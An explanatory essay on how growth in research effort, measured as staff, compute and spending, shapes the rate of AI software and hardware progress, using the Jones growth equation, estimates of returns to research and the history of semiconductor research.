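# Endogenous research and development: how investment in hardware and software research changes the rate of AI progress

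## Why the pace of AI progress depends on research effort

Forecasters of artificial intelligence have borrowed the assumption of endogenous research and development from growth economics. It holds that a technology improves because people work on improving it, so progress speeds up or slows down as the amount of work changes. The alternative is an exogenous trend, which is set outside the model and depends only on time. AI forecasts often use exogenous trends. For example, a forecaster may find that a measure has tripled every year for several years, then extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a given level.

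AI companies were also multiplying their staff and computers while the measure tripled, and they may not be able to keep that up. But AI systems now do part of the research, which could increase total effort faster than hiring ever did.

### More hardware, better hardware, better software

Training an AI model requires an enormous number of arithmetic operations, known as compute, performed on specialised chips. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Developers achieved this growth by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and using better chips.

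More chips and longer runs both cost money, and training costs have risen about 3.5× a year. Better chips raise hardware price-performance, the computations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI measures this by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. The result has grown about 49% a year since 2023, but unevenly. It barely rose until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers shifted their spending to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the 5× annual growth that Epoch AI reports for training compute, although the series cover different years. By these figures, most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending and the rest from better chips.

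Software is everything besides hardware: the algorithms, the data, the code and the way a company runs its training. Its level, A, is algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If last year's result now takes half the compute, A has doubled. In the paper's example, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

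Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who keeps the same chips and doubles algorithmic efficiency can train a model that used to need twice as many chips. This measure puts hardware and software on one scale, but it assumes that a software improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every model size, which may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others that found efficiency gains of 1.5× a year for small models and 2.5× a year at the frontier. If so, some of the benefit of new algorithms arrives only when developers also have more compute.

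Efficiency is also narrower than intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that models in which A measures computational efficiency describe growth in the quantity of AI labour, but not how much smarter each system becomes. Prices are a poor substitute for A. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5 to 10× a year for frontier models, but part of that fall comes from economic forces and cheaper hardware rather than better algorithms.

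The distinction between hardware and software matters because they respond to research at very different speeds. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a company can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately, whereas a better chip requires manufacturing and construction cycles that take years.

### Growth factors, doublings and elasticities

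Some sources give growth as a factor per year and others as a doubling time. The conversion is

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly factor).

Something that triples every year has a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln 3, or about 7.6 months. Something that doubles every 8 months grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. The GPT-2 figure, a factor of 700 over seven years, is about 9.5 doublings, or one roughly every 9 months.

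The main reason to count in doublings is that they can be added, while growth factors have to be multiplied. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for hardware and a round factor of three for software, as Cunningham and colleagues do.

| | Factor per year | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5 | 1.8 | 6.6 months |
| Hardware price-performance | 1.49 | 0.6 | 21 months |
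| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 1.6 | 7.6 months |
| Effective compute (all of the above) | about 16 | 4.0 | 3.0 months |

Software accounts for about 1.6 of the roughly four doublings of effective compute each year. If spending stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would still double a little more than twice a year. But research might also slow, because the same spending pays for it.

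An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If the elasticity of discovery with respect to research effort is 0.5, then 1% more effort gives about 0.5% more discovery per year, and twice the effort gives 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as much.

### Three uses of compute

Discussions of AI computing usually divide it into training and inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, object that this leaves out most of what research computers do. Before a company trains the model it will release, it runs trials at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. It is better to separate:

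- training compute, which goes into the final runs that produce released models;
- experimental compute, which goes into finding out what works;
- inference compute, which runs finished models.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs (9.6% in Denain and Wu's figures). Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026, with final runs accounting for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The OpenAI numbers are rough because they come from investor documents that journalists saw and include projections for the last quarter. They also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the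 computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending. Even so, the gap between final runs and the rest of research compute is too wide for these problems to reverse it.

Training compute multiplied by A gives effective compute. Experimental compute is one of the inputs that produce A, so it belongs to research effort, R, along with staff. Inference compute mostly serves customers, but some of it runs AI agents that write code and carry out experiments for the company's researchers, and that part also belongs to R.

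An analyst who confuses total compute, research compute and the training compute of a single model can get even the direction of change wrong. OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The share that went to research and development fell from almost three quarters of spending in 2024 to about half of compute in 2025, so research compute grew roughly threefold. Yet Epoch AI also reported that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which on its own could suggest that the company was scaling back.

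### An exogenous and an endogenous forecast

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, provide a clear case of an exogenous trend. They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, its training data and its date. Better software enters the formula as a multiplier on size and data. For size it reads

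effective size = actual size × e^(α′ × (Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ a reference year and α′ a constant that they estimate. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. An earlier study with a similar method, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), arrived at about 9 months for image recognition. Nothing is wrong with this as a measurement of the past. But the only thing that moves the software term is the date. Had half the researchers gone home in 2018, the formula would still predict the same efficiency for 2023.

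In an endogenous account, efficiency tripled each year partly because research effort was growing too. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that effort also grew about 3× a year, based on staff numbers at the leading companies, which rose 2 to 3× a year, and the world's stock of AI chips, which grew about 3.3× a year. Their estimate is a working assumption, since hardly anyone outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets.

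A toy calculation shows what difference this makes. Suppose that efficiency doubles whenever the running total of all past research effort doubles, and that effort has tripled every year for a long time. The running total has then tripled every year as well, and so has efficiency. An exogenous forecaster and an endogenous one looking at that history would both predict a tripling next year and a factor of 81 over four years. Now let the growth of effort change:

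| Growth of research effort from now on | Efficiency gain after one year | Efficiency gain after four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1× | 5.4× |
| 1.5× a year | 2.4× | 12× |
| 3× a year, as before | 3× | 81× |
| 5× a year | 3.7× | about 430× |

The exogenous forecast is the same in every row: 3× a year, or 81× over four years. The four-year forecast is too high by a factor of 15 if research effort stays flat, and too low by a factor of 5 if effort grows 5× a year.

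The first year is much less informative. Its values run from 2.1× to 3.7×, while Ho and colleagues' confidence interval, converted to yearly factors, runs from 1.8× to 5.3×. One year of such imprecise data could not show whether the research budget was flat or growing rapidly. The smooth part of the record doesn't show which account is right either, because research effort rose steadily with time throughout it. Distinguishing the two accounts requires data from a period, or another industry, in which effort grew at a different rate.

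There are decent reasons to lean toward treating AI progress as endogenous before seeing such evidence. Chan and colleagues argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if the researchers worked ten times more slowly, which seems right. Still, simple extrapolation needs only one number, and it works as long as research effort keeps its pace. An endogenous forecast needs estimates of both how much research achieves and how much research there will be, and a bad estimate of either can make it less accurate than simple extrapolation.

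How much that matters depends on whether research effort is departing from its past trend, and there are signs of both slower and faster growth. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, which suggests that one input to research is growing more slowly. Another seems to be growing very fast. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though its statement doesn't give the starting share.

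### Where the idea comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ord recounts that Ray Solomonoff wrote down equations for such a process in 1985, with AI labour speeding up the improvement of computer chips. Good's argument did not allow for research getting harder, which economists later added. Growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow permanently faster, yet the number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen more than fivefold since the early 1950s without growth accelerating. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) proposed a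 version that fitted this record, in which research drives growth but the long-run rate depends on things outside the model, such as population growth. Ord describes Jones's equation as including two effects that slow progress: researchers get in each other's way, and ideas become harder to find. In 2017 Aghion, Jones and Jones derived conditions under which growth accelerates or even explodes when AI automates work, including research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model applied similar reasoning to the compute and software of AI itself. The papers of 2025 and 2026 have mostly tried to quantify the feedback loop or identify what might stall it, such as a shortage of experimental compute or tasks that AI cannot yet do. They also disagree about the mathematics. Davidson and three co-authors extended the theory in 2026 to several technologies that improve one another and to the money that AI earns, while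 Ord argues that the usual equations make runaway growth look easier than it is because they leave out the time that each round of improvement takes.

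## The growth equation, read in doublings

The toy calculation with running totals of effort was a special case of an equation that most of the literature on AI and research uses. It comes from the 1995 paper by Jones that tied growth to research without letting growth run away:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which the software level, A, is rising. R is current research effort, and λ and β are constants. Many papers put another constant in front, which equals 1 with suitable units of time and effort.

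### The terms of the equation

The exponent λ, the returns to parallel effort, describes how the pace of discovery changes when more people work at once. If λ were 1, doubling effort would double the discoveries per month. It is usually lower, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling effort multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of economic studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

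The exponent β, idea difficulty, is easier to read after dividing both sides by A. That gives the growth rate of software, g_A, which is how Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes the equation:

g_A = R^λ · A^(−β)

With β = 0.5, each doubling of A divides the growth rate that a given effort can sustain by 2^0.5, or 1.41. The same effort still adds more to A each month, because the monthly addition is proportional to A^0.5 and so rises 1.41-fold when A doubles. The growth rate falls because A itself has risen twofold. The additions shrink only when β exceeds 1. Jones thinks this is true of the American economy as a whole, with β around 3 if λ is 1.

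Setting λ and β to particular values gives other growth models. If both are zero, neither effort nor past progress matters and A grows at a fixed rate, which is the exogenous trend. If λ = 1 and β = 0, a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth forever. This is Paul Romer's 1990 model, one of several that the record of American research contradicted. The toy calculation set both constants to 1.

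Erdil and colleagues recommend the equation only when A is a measure that should eventually grow exponentially if effort does. Algorithmic efficiency plausibly meets this condition. A test score that rises by the same number of points each time effort doubles would grow only linearly, so an analyst would have to exponentiate it first.

It is also hard to confirm statistically that research effort affects progress at all. Erdil and colleagues tested the equation on American productivity and could not reject, at any standard significance level, the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect. They could reject it for computer chess (p = 0.004), but they call even that evidence weak because they could not rule out that progress influenced effort. A failed test on noisy data is weak evidence that researchers have no effect, but it does mean that the case for the equation rests partly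 on common sense.

### Balanced growth

Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and suppose that research effort doubles every 12 months. These values are illustrative, and they will serve for the rest of the section. To find how fast A grows, take logarithms of the equation for g_A and differentiate with respect to time:

d ln(g_A)/dt = λ·g_R − β·g_A

Here g_R is the growth rate of effort, and the left side is the proportional rate at which growth speeds up or slows down. Rising effort adds λ·g_R to this rate, while the increasing difficulty of finding ideas subtracts β·g_A. Groth (2015), in *Lecture notes in Economic Growth*, derives a version for λ = 1 in which the skill of researchers has its own growth term, so better training has the same kind of effect as more hiring. Cunningham and colleagues reach the same expression without assuming that λ and β stay constant.

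If software grows too fast for the effort behind it, ideas get harder faster than effort grows, and growth slows. If it grows too slowly, the push from effort wins and growth picks up. The two forces cancel on the balanced growth path, where effort and software each grow at a constant rate. Setting the left side to zero gives

g_A = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. A doubling time is ln 2 divided by a growth rate, so the same result reads

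doubling time of A = doubling time of R ÷ r.

In the example r is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and A doubles every 12/1.2 = 10 months. As a check, effort grows 2^(10/12) = 1.78-fold in 10 months, which by itself would raise the pace by a factor of 1.78^0.6 = 1.41. Over the same 10 months A doubles, which by itself would cut the pace by the same factor, so growth continues at the same rate.

When r is above 1, software doubles more often than effort does. That alone doesn't make progress accelerate. An r of 1 becomes the threshold for acceleration when AI supplies the effort, because software (A) then feeds back into effort (R).

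### Four changes in research effort

Suppose that effort has doubled every 12 months for a long time, and then something changes. Erdil and colleagues solve the equation exactly and find that, over any period, A^β rises by β times the accumulated total of R^λ. Their solution gives the following results for this example.

| Effort from now on | Doubling time of A after one year | After four years | Eventually | Total gain in A after one year | After four years |
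|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 12 months, as before | 10 months | 10 months | 10 months | 2.3× | 28× |
| Frozen at today's level | 14 months | 27 months | Lengthens without limit | 2.0× | 7× |
| Doubles overnight, then grows as before | 7.8 months | 9.4 months | 10 months | 3.2× | 56× |
| Doubles every 6 months | 7.2 months | 5.2 months | 5 months | 2.7× | 210× |
| Doubles every 24 months | 11.9 months | 15.6 months | 20 months | 2.1× | 13× |

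If research effort is held constant, A keeps rising because the researchers are still working, but each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. The first takes 12 months, the next 17, then 24, then 34. The slowdown is hard to see from the first doubling alone.

A one-off doubling of effort immediately makes progress 1.52 times as fast, cutting the doubling time of A from 10 months to 6.6. The speedup then fades, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. The pace is 29% above its old path after one year, 17% after two and 4% after five. A eventually ends up 2^1.2, or 2.3, times as high as it would have been, but this takes years. The gain is 1.4-fold after one year and 2.1-fold after five. The final gain amounts to a 12-month lead over the old schedule, because doubling effort today raises it to the level it would otherwise have reached in 12 months.

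If the growth rate of effort rises permanently, so that effort doubles every 6 months, A's doubling time approaches 5 months and stays there for as long as spending can keep up. After a year, effort is four times its starting level under both this faster growth and the overnight doubling, but the overnight doubling has produced more progress (3.2× against 2.7×) because the extra effort arrived earlier. After four years, the faster growth has produced more progress (210× against 56×).

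Economists describe this as the difference between a level effect and a growth effect, and level effects can be large enough to look like growth effects for decades. American income per person, for example, has grown about 2% a year since the 1950s. Jones attributes only about 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth, the one source that can continue indefinitely in his model. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, a rising share of people doing research and better use of talent, none of which can increase forever. Similarly, an AI company that uses half its computers for research can double that input only once by taking the other half away from its customers.

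If effort grows more slowly instead, doubling every 24 months, A's doubling time rises slowly toward 20 months. Four years after the slowdown began, it is still under 16 months.

### The adjustment lag

The delay follows from the equation for d ln(g_A)/dt, in which a change in g_R immediately affects how fast g_A changes, but not g_A itself. On the day that effort switches from doubling every 12 months to every 6, software is still doubling every 10 months. Its growth rate then rises until ideas are getting harder to find fast enough to offset the faster growth in effort.

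Jones gives the time needed to cover half the distance from an initial growth rate g₀ to the new balanced rate g*:

half-adjustment time = ln(1 + g*/g₀) ÷ (β·g*)

In the example, growth takes 16 months to get halfway to its faster rate, but 23 months to get halfway down after the slowdown. The second adjustment takes longer because ideas get harder to find only as A rises, so when A rises slowly, the difficulty also rises slowly.

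National economies adjust far more slowly than this. Jones calculates that when productivity growth falls from 2% a year towards a balanced 1%, half the adjustment takes 14 years if β is 3 and about 200 years if β is 0.2. AI software has been growing at many times those rates, which shortens the lag to months or a few years.

That is still long enough to mislead. Six months after the growth rate of effort doubles, the doubling time of A has fallen only from 10 months to 8.3. Measurements as imprecise as those of Ho and colleagues would not show the change, so an observer who saw research budgets rise sharply without faster progress might wrongly conclude that effort doesn't matter.

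The length of the lag also depends on more than r, so r alone is not enough for a forecast. Suppose λ were 0.3 and β 0.25. Their ratio would still be 1.2, and the balanced growth path would be identical. But doubling effort overnight would now raise the pace only 1.23-fold, and freezing effort would stretch each doubling by a factor of 1.19 instead of 1.41. If effort began growing faster, the pace of progress would take 32 months to get halfway to its new growth path. The ratio determines the long-run path, λ determines the immediate response to a change in effort, and β determines how quickly growth approaches that path. Estimating λ and β separately takes much more data than estimating their ratio. Erdil and colleagues show that an analyst needs the level of A on at least four dates, even if the data contain no noise.

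### Current effort and cumulative effort

Papers define r in two ways that sound different. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, count how many times output doubles when *cumulative* inputs (the total over all past years) double. They argue that today's technology depends on all past work, and that it would not double overnight if the workforce did. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of A by the growth rate of *current* effort.

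The two definitions agree when effort grows at a steady rate. If effort has always doubled every 12 months, then all past effort adds up to about 17 months of effort at today's rate. That multiple stays constant, so the total doubles whenever current effort doubles.

Current and cumulative effort stop doubling together once effort leaves its steady path. If effort is frozen at a constant level, current effort never doubles again, but cumulative effort does, at longer and longer intervals. In the long run, A doubles twice for each doubling of cumulative effort, compared with 1.2 times on the steady path. The rate is higher because λ reduces the return from adding people who work at the same time, whereas under a freeze the extra effort comes from the same people working longer. A team of 100 working for two years and a team of 200 working for one supply the same cumulative effort, but with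 λ = 0.6 the smaller team adds 1.32 times as much to A^β. The equation uses accumulated R^λ, which equals accumulated effort only when λ is 1.

This matters when estimating r from a short period. The simplest method is to divide the growth of A by the growth of effort over the same period. In the year after effort starts to double every 6 months, effort doubles twice and A doubles 1.44 times, which gives an r of 0.72. In the year after effort slows to doubling every 24 months, the same method gives 2.2. The true value is 1.2 in both years. Erdil and colleagues consider this method good enough for a rough estimate, but warn that it can differ from more careful estimates by a factor of three or more in realistic cases. A low ratio during an investment boom is therefore weak evidence that returns have fallen.

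### Turning spending into effort

R is a quantity, but company accounts list spending in dollars. Cunningham and colleagues give two ways to convert that spending into R. One adds up the growth of each input, and the other removes price changes from total spending.

Adding up inputs requires weights. Suppose that a company gets as much research as it can for its money. It will then buy each input up to the point where another dollar achieves the same everywhere, since otherwise it could gain by moving money from one input to another. If half the budget goes on staff, 1% more staff costs 0.5% of the budget, and so adds 0.5% to research effort. The weight of each input is its share of the cost:

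g_R = (staff share × growth of staff) + (compute share × growth of compute)

This assumes that doubling every input doubles R. The assumption doesn't restrict the model, because R is an index without natural units and λ captures any gains or losses from larger scale.

Now take a company whose research spending grows 2.5-fold in a year. It spends half on staff, whose pay rises 10%, and half on compute, whose price falls 30%. That fall is close to the recent trend in hardware price-performance. If the shares stay at one half, the company's staff grows by 2.5/1.1, or 2.27-fold, and its compute by 2.5/0.7, or 3.57-fold. The weights apply to growth rates, so they become exponents on growth factors:

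2.27^0.5 × 3.57^0.5 = 2.85

Deflating the spending gives the same answer. The combined price of inputs changes by a factor of 1.1^0.5 × 0.7^0.5 = 0.877, and dividing the 2.5-fold growth in spending by 0.877 again gives 2.85. Spending therefore doubled 1.3 times and effort 1.5 times. With r = 1.2 and effort growing steadily at that rate, software would double 1.8 times a year, while a forecaster who used raw spending would predict 1.6 doublings.

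The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are poor. Economists who study older industries often divide research spending by researchers' wages. In the example, that method would give 2.27-fold growth in effort and leave out the fall in computer prices. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, since compute prices fall rapidly and wages don't. The cost shares are also uncertain, because a company's budget is based on what it believes its researchers and computers contribute, and it may be wrong.

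Rapid growth in spending also changes input prices. If competition for researchers had raised pay by 50% instead of 10%, the same budget would have bought only a 2.44-fold increase in effort. Erdil and colleagues expect this problem to be worst in fields that already spend heavily on research, and AI now looks like one of them. They add that a wage index may not capture the whole problem, because a company's new hires may be less productive than its existing researchers.

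### Returns to labour and returns to all inputs

The r in the example is for all inputs together. If the company doubled its staff and kept its compute unchanged, research effort would rise by 2^0.5, or 1.41, because staff account for half the cost. A sustained doubling of staff would then eventually yield 0.6 doublings of software instead of 1.2. In general,

r for labour alone = labour's share of the cost × r for all inputs.

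The formula holds near the current mix of inputs. If a company kept adding people without adding computers, each new person might contribute less, depending on how well people can substitute for computers.

Papers report r both for all research inputs and for labour alone, sometimes in adjacent sentences. For computer chips, Davidson and colleagues start from an r of about 5 for all the inputs to hardware research, then assume that human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, which gives an r of about 3 for labour alone. They use the lower figure because they are asking what would happen if AI replaced the people, which would add labour but not laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues combine staff and compute in R, so their r is for all inputs.

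The ratio of software growth to headcount growth differs from the labour-only value, although the two are easily confused. In the spending example, staff grows by 1.18 doublings a year and software by 1.81, so the ratio is 1.5. It is higher than 1.2 because dividing by headcount alone attributes all the gains from additional computers to the researchers. The same company and equation can therefore give 0.6, 1.2 or 1.5 depending on what the analyst divides by, and only the last two are above 1. Erdil and colleagues had to use counts of publishing authors for several kinds of software because nothing better was available.

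This difficulty arises in the simplest scenario of Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, where a fixed stock of computers runs AI researchers and their thinking is the only input. The article warns that this scenario will overstate the case for runaway growth if experiments also matter and software progress doesn't greatly reduce the compute they need. An estimate of r from a period when the numbers of researchers and computers both grew has to be scaled down before it is applied to a future in which only the number of researchers grows.

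## The historical record for hardware

Computer chips have one of the longest usable records of research effort and progress. The number of transistors on a processor has doubled about every two years since 1971, a trend known as Moore's law after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore. Chip companies had to keep expanding their research to maintain that pace, even though the steady trend looks exogenous. Their accounts show roughly how much the research grew.

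### Eighteen times the research for the same growth

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. They divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the number of graduates the money could have hired. By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The 2020 journal version gives the same figure.

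They measured progress by transistor density, which they assumed grew at a constant continuous rate of 35% a year, doubling every two years. Over those 43 years, density doubled 21.5 times, while effort doubled 4.2 times, or about once every 10 years. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5.

Bloom and colleagues instead report the result as idea difficulty, β. With λ set to 1, they get a β of 0.2, which implies the same r of 5. They also tried a λ of 0.75, which would lower β to about 0.15 but leave r, the ratio of the two growth rates, unchanged.

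The same calculation for other industries gives much lower returns. The last column of the table is 1/β, and research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort.

| Measure of progress | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of listed US companies, over three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Productivity of the whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
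| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 3.3–6.1% | 3.7–6.8 | 0.15–0.27 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have the lowest β in the table. Bloom and colleagues explain that chip research expanded unusually fast, probably because so many industries wanted better computers. With many more people looking for ideas, the industry used up the easy ones sooner.

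The table's comparison between industries is less exact than it looks, because r depends on the units used to measure progress. Halving a transistor's width lets four fit where one did before, so an analyst who tracked width instead of density would count half as many doublings and get an r of 2.5 from the same history. No such change of units would raise corn's r to the level of chips, but the figure of five doublings per doubling of research is for density and doesn't necessarily apply to other measures.

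### Which companies count

Bloom and colleagues repeated the estimate with different rules for counting research and published the rise in research effort under each rule. Each figure can be used to calculate a value of r.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's spending, scaled by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8× | 7.2 |
| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and newer makers of memory and other chips | 11× | 6.2 |
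| Baseline | 18× | 5.2 |
| All spending by chip companies, with half weight for conglomerates and newer makers of memory and other chips | 26× | 4.6 |
| Intel only, scaled by patents | 347× | 2.5 |

The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of the 347-fold rise reflects its growth from a start-up into a large company. The patent-scaled figures exclude nearly all of Intel's later research, because semiconductor patents fell from 75% of its total in 1970 to 8% in 2010. That may be right for transistor density, since much of Intel's later work concerned other things, but it would be wrong for the speed of a finished processor, which also depends on how engineers arrange the transistors.

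Two further problems push the estimate of r upward. Dividing spending by graduate incomes leaves out the falling price of the computers that chip designers use, so true effort probably rose more than 18-fold. Chip companies also benefited from outside work, for example in materials science. Bloom and colleagues point out that this would raise measured research productivity, so it can't explain the decline they found. But it does matter for a forecast, because if chip companies doubled their own research while materials science carried on as before, they would probably get fewer than five doublings of density.

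### Density, dollars and watts

AI developers care about transistors only as a means to cheap computation. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* estimates r with computations per dollar as the output. His estimate isn't fully independent of Bloom and colleagues' work, because he used their patent-scaled spending series and extended it past 2015. But he adjusted spending for general inflation rather than wages, and he compared progress with cumulative rather than current research.

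| Period | Doubling time of cumulative research | Doubling time of computations per dollar | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.2 years | 1.1 years | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 12.8 years | 3.0 years | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics chips only | 12.8 years | 2.5 years | 5.2 |

Davidson uses 5.2 as his central estimate because most AI runs on graphics processors (GPUs). This is close to Bloom and colleagues' figure for density, but partly by coincidence. Using Davidson's own research series for 1970 to 2018, r is 4.4 for density and 6.7 for computations per dollar.

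The slowdown after 2008 is more informative than either average because it is one of the few times when the growth of research effort changed noticeably. Had r stayed at 7.1, slower growth in research would have lengthened the doubling time of computations per dollar from 1.1 to 1.8 years. It actually lengthened to 3 years. The endogenous account therefore explains a bit more than half of the fall in the growth rate, while a simple extrapolation from 2008 would have predicted none of it. The rest must have another cause, such as falling returns. A sceptic could say that harder physical problems caused the slowdown and only happened to coincide with slower growth in research budgets, and one episode can't rule that out.

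Energy efficiency is the other common measure, since electricity and cooling limit how many chips a data centre can run. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, which Rahman wrote before Nvidia's Blackwell chips came out, reports that leading AI chips' computations per second per watt have doubled every two years. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, also by Rahman, reports slightly slower growth for performance per chip. If these trends cover roughly the same years as Davidson's GPU series, they give r values of about 6.2 and 5.7. Performance per chip is the least useful of these measures, because a manufacturer can raise it by building a larger and more expensive chip.

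For recent decades, r is about 5 to 6 whether it is calculated using dollars, watts or chips. It varies much more with the period and companies chosen.

### Price-performance since 2023

The price-performance of AI chips has recently improved faster than in Davidson's GPU series. Epoch AI estimates that it has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but performs roughly 200 times as well. It therefore delivers 37 times the performance per dollar, which also works out to a doubling about every 1.7 years.

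Some of the measured improvement in price-performance has little to do with research on chips. An H100 bought at the end of 2025 gave 25% more performance per dollar than one bought in early 2023. Epoch AI used the same specifications for both, so the gain came entirely from inflation and a lower price. Profit margins matter even more. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, probably mainly because Epoch AI prices Google's chips near what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay. If buyers moved from Nvidia to Google, measured price-performance would jump without any new invention.

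The figures also use peak performance from specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach, and count only purchase prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a longer series that also draws on Epoch AI's data, likewise leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure costs. Neither series would show an improvement if a new chip halved electricity costs at the same price and peak performance.

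Nobody has published a matching series for research effort since 2023, so r can't be recalculated from the new trend. If the relevant research was still growing about 5% a year, as semiconductor research overall did in the 2010s, r would be about 8. If it was growing 19% a year, as Davidson found for Nvidia's research between 2016 and 2021, r would be about 2. Research on AI chips has probably grown much faster than chip research in general, so the recent speed-up is not good evidence that returns have improved.

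### Learning by making

Some economists and engineers credit production rather than research. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build a given model of aeroplane fell as a power law of the number already built. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) recounts, he put this down to workers gaining experience and getting better tools. The general form, known as Wright's law or the learning curve, is

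cost = c₀ × Q^(−w),

where Q is cumulative production and c₀ and w are constants. Every doubling of Q lowers the cost by the same proportion. With w = 0.32, for example, each doubling makes the product 20% cheaper.

The growth equation gives nearly the same curve, but with cumulative research on the horizontal axis. When λ is 1, A^β rises in proportion to cumulative research, so over the long run A is a power law of cumulative research with exponent r.

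The effects of research, production and time on hardware performance are very hard to separate while research and production grow steadily. Suppose that research doubles every 10 years, chip production every 4 years and performance per dollar every 2 years. One analyst could conclude that each doubling of research brings five doublings of performance per dollar, another that each doubling of production brings two, and a third could simply extend the trend over time. All three models would fit the past perfectly and make the same forecast for as long as research and production keep growing at the same rates. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) credits Devendra Sahal with first noticing, in 1979, that exponential production growth and exponential cost decline together produce Wright's law.

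Irregular growth in production would help separate its effect from that of time. But the same paper shows that adding up production over many years smooths out its ups and downs, so even a volatile industry's cumulative total looks like a steady exponential. Cumulative research has the same problem. When Nagy and colleagues compared forecasting rules on 62 products in 2013, Wright's law did only marginally better than a time trend, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019). Even a good fit wouldn't show that production lowers costs, because if chips get cheaper for some other reason, customers buy more of them, and cost will still fall as production rises.

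The explanations make different predictions about a surge in demand. Suppose that chip production doubles overnight and then grows as before, with research budgets unchanged. Under Wright's law, cumulative production now grows twice as fast, so costs also fall twice as fast at first, and the effect fades over the following years. In the research model, costs keep falling at the old rate until some of the extra revenue reaches the laboratories. If companies doubled research but not production, the research model would predict that costs fall faster, and Wright's law would predict no change in the rate. A time trend predicts no change in either case.

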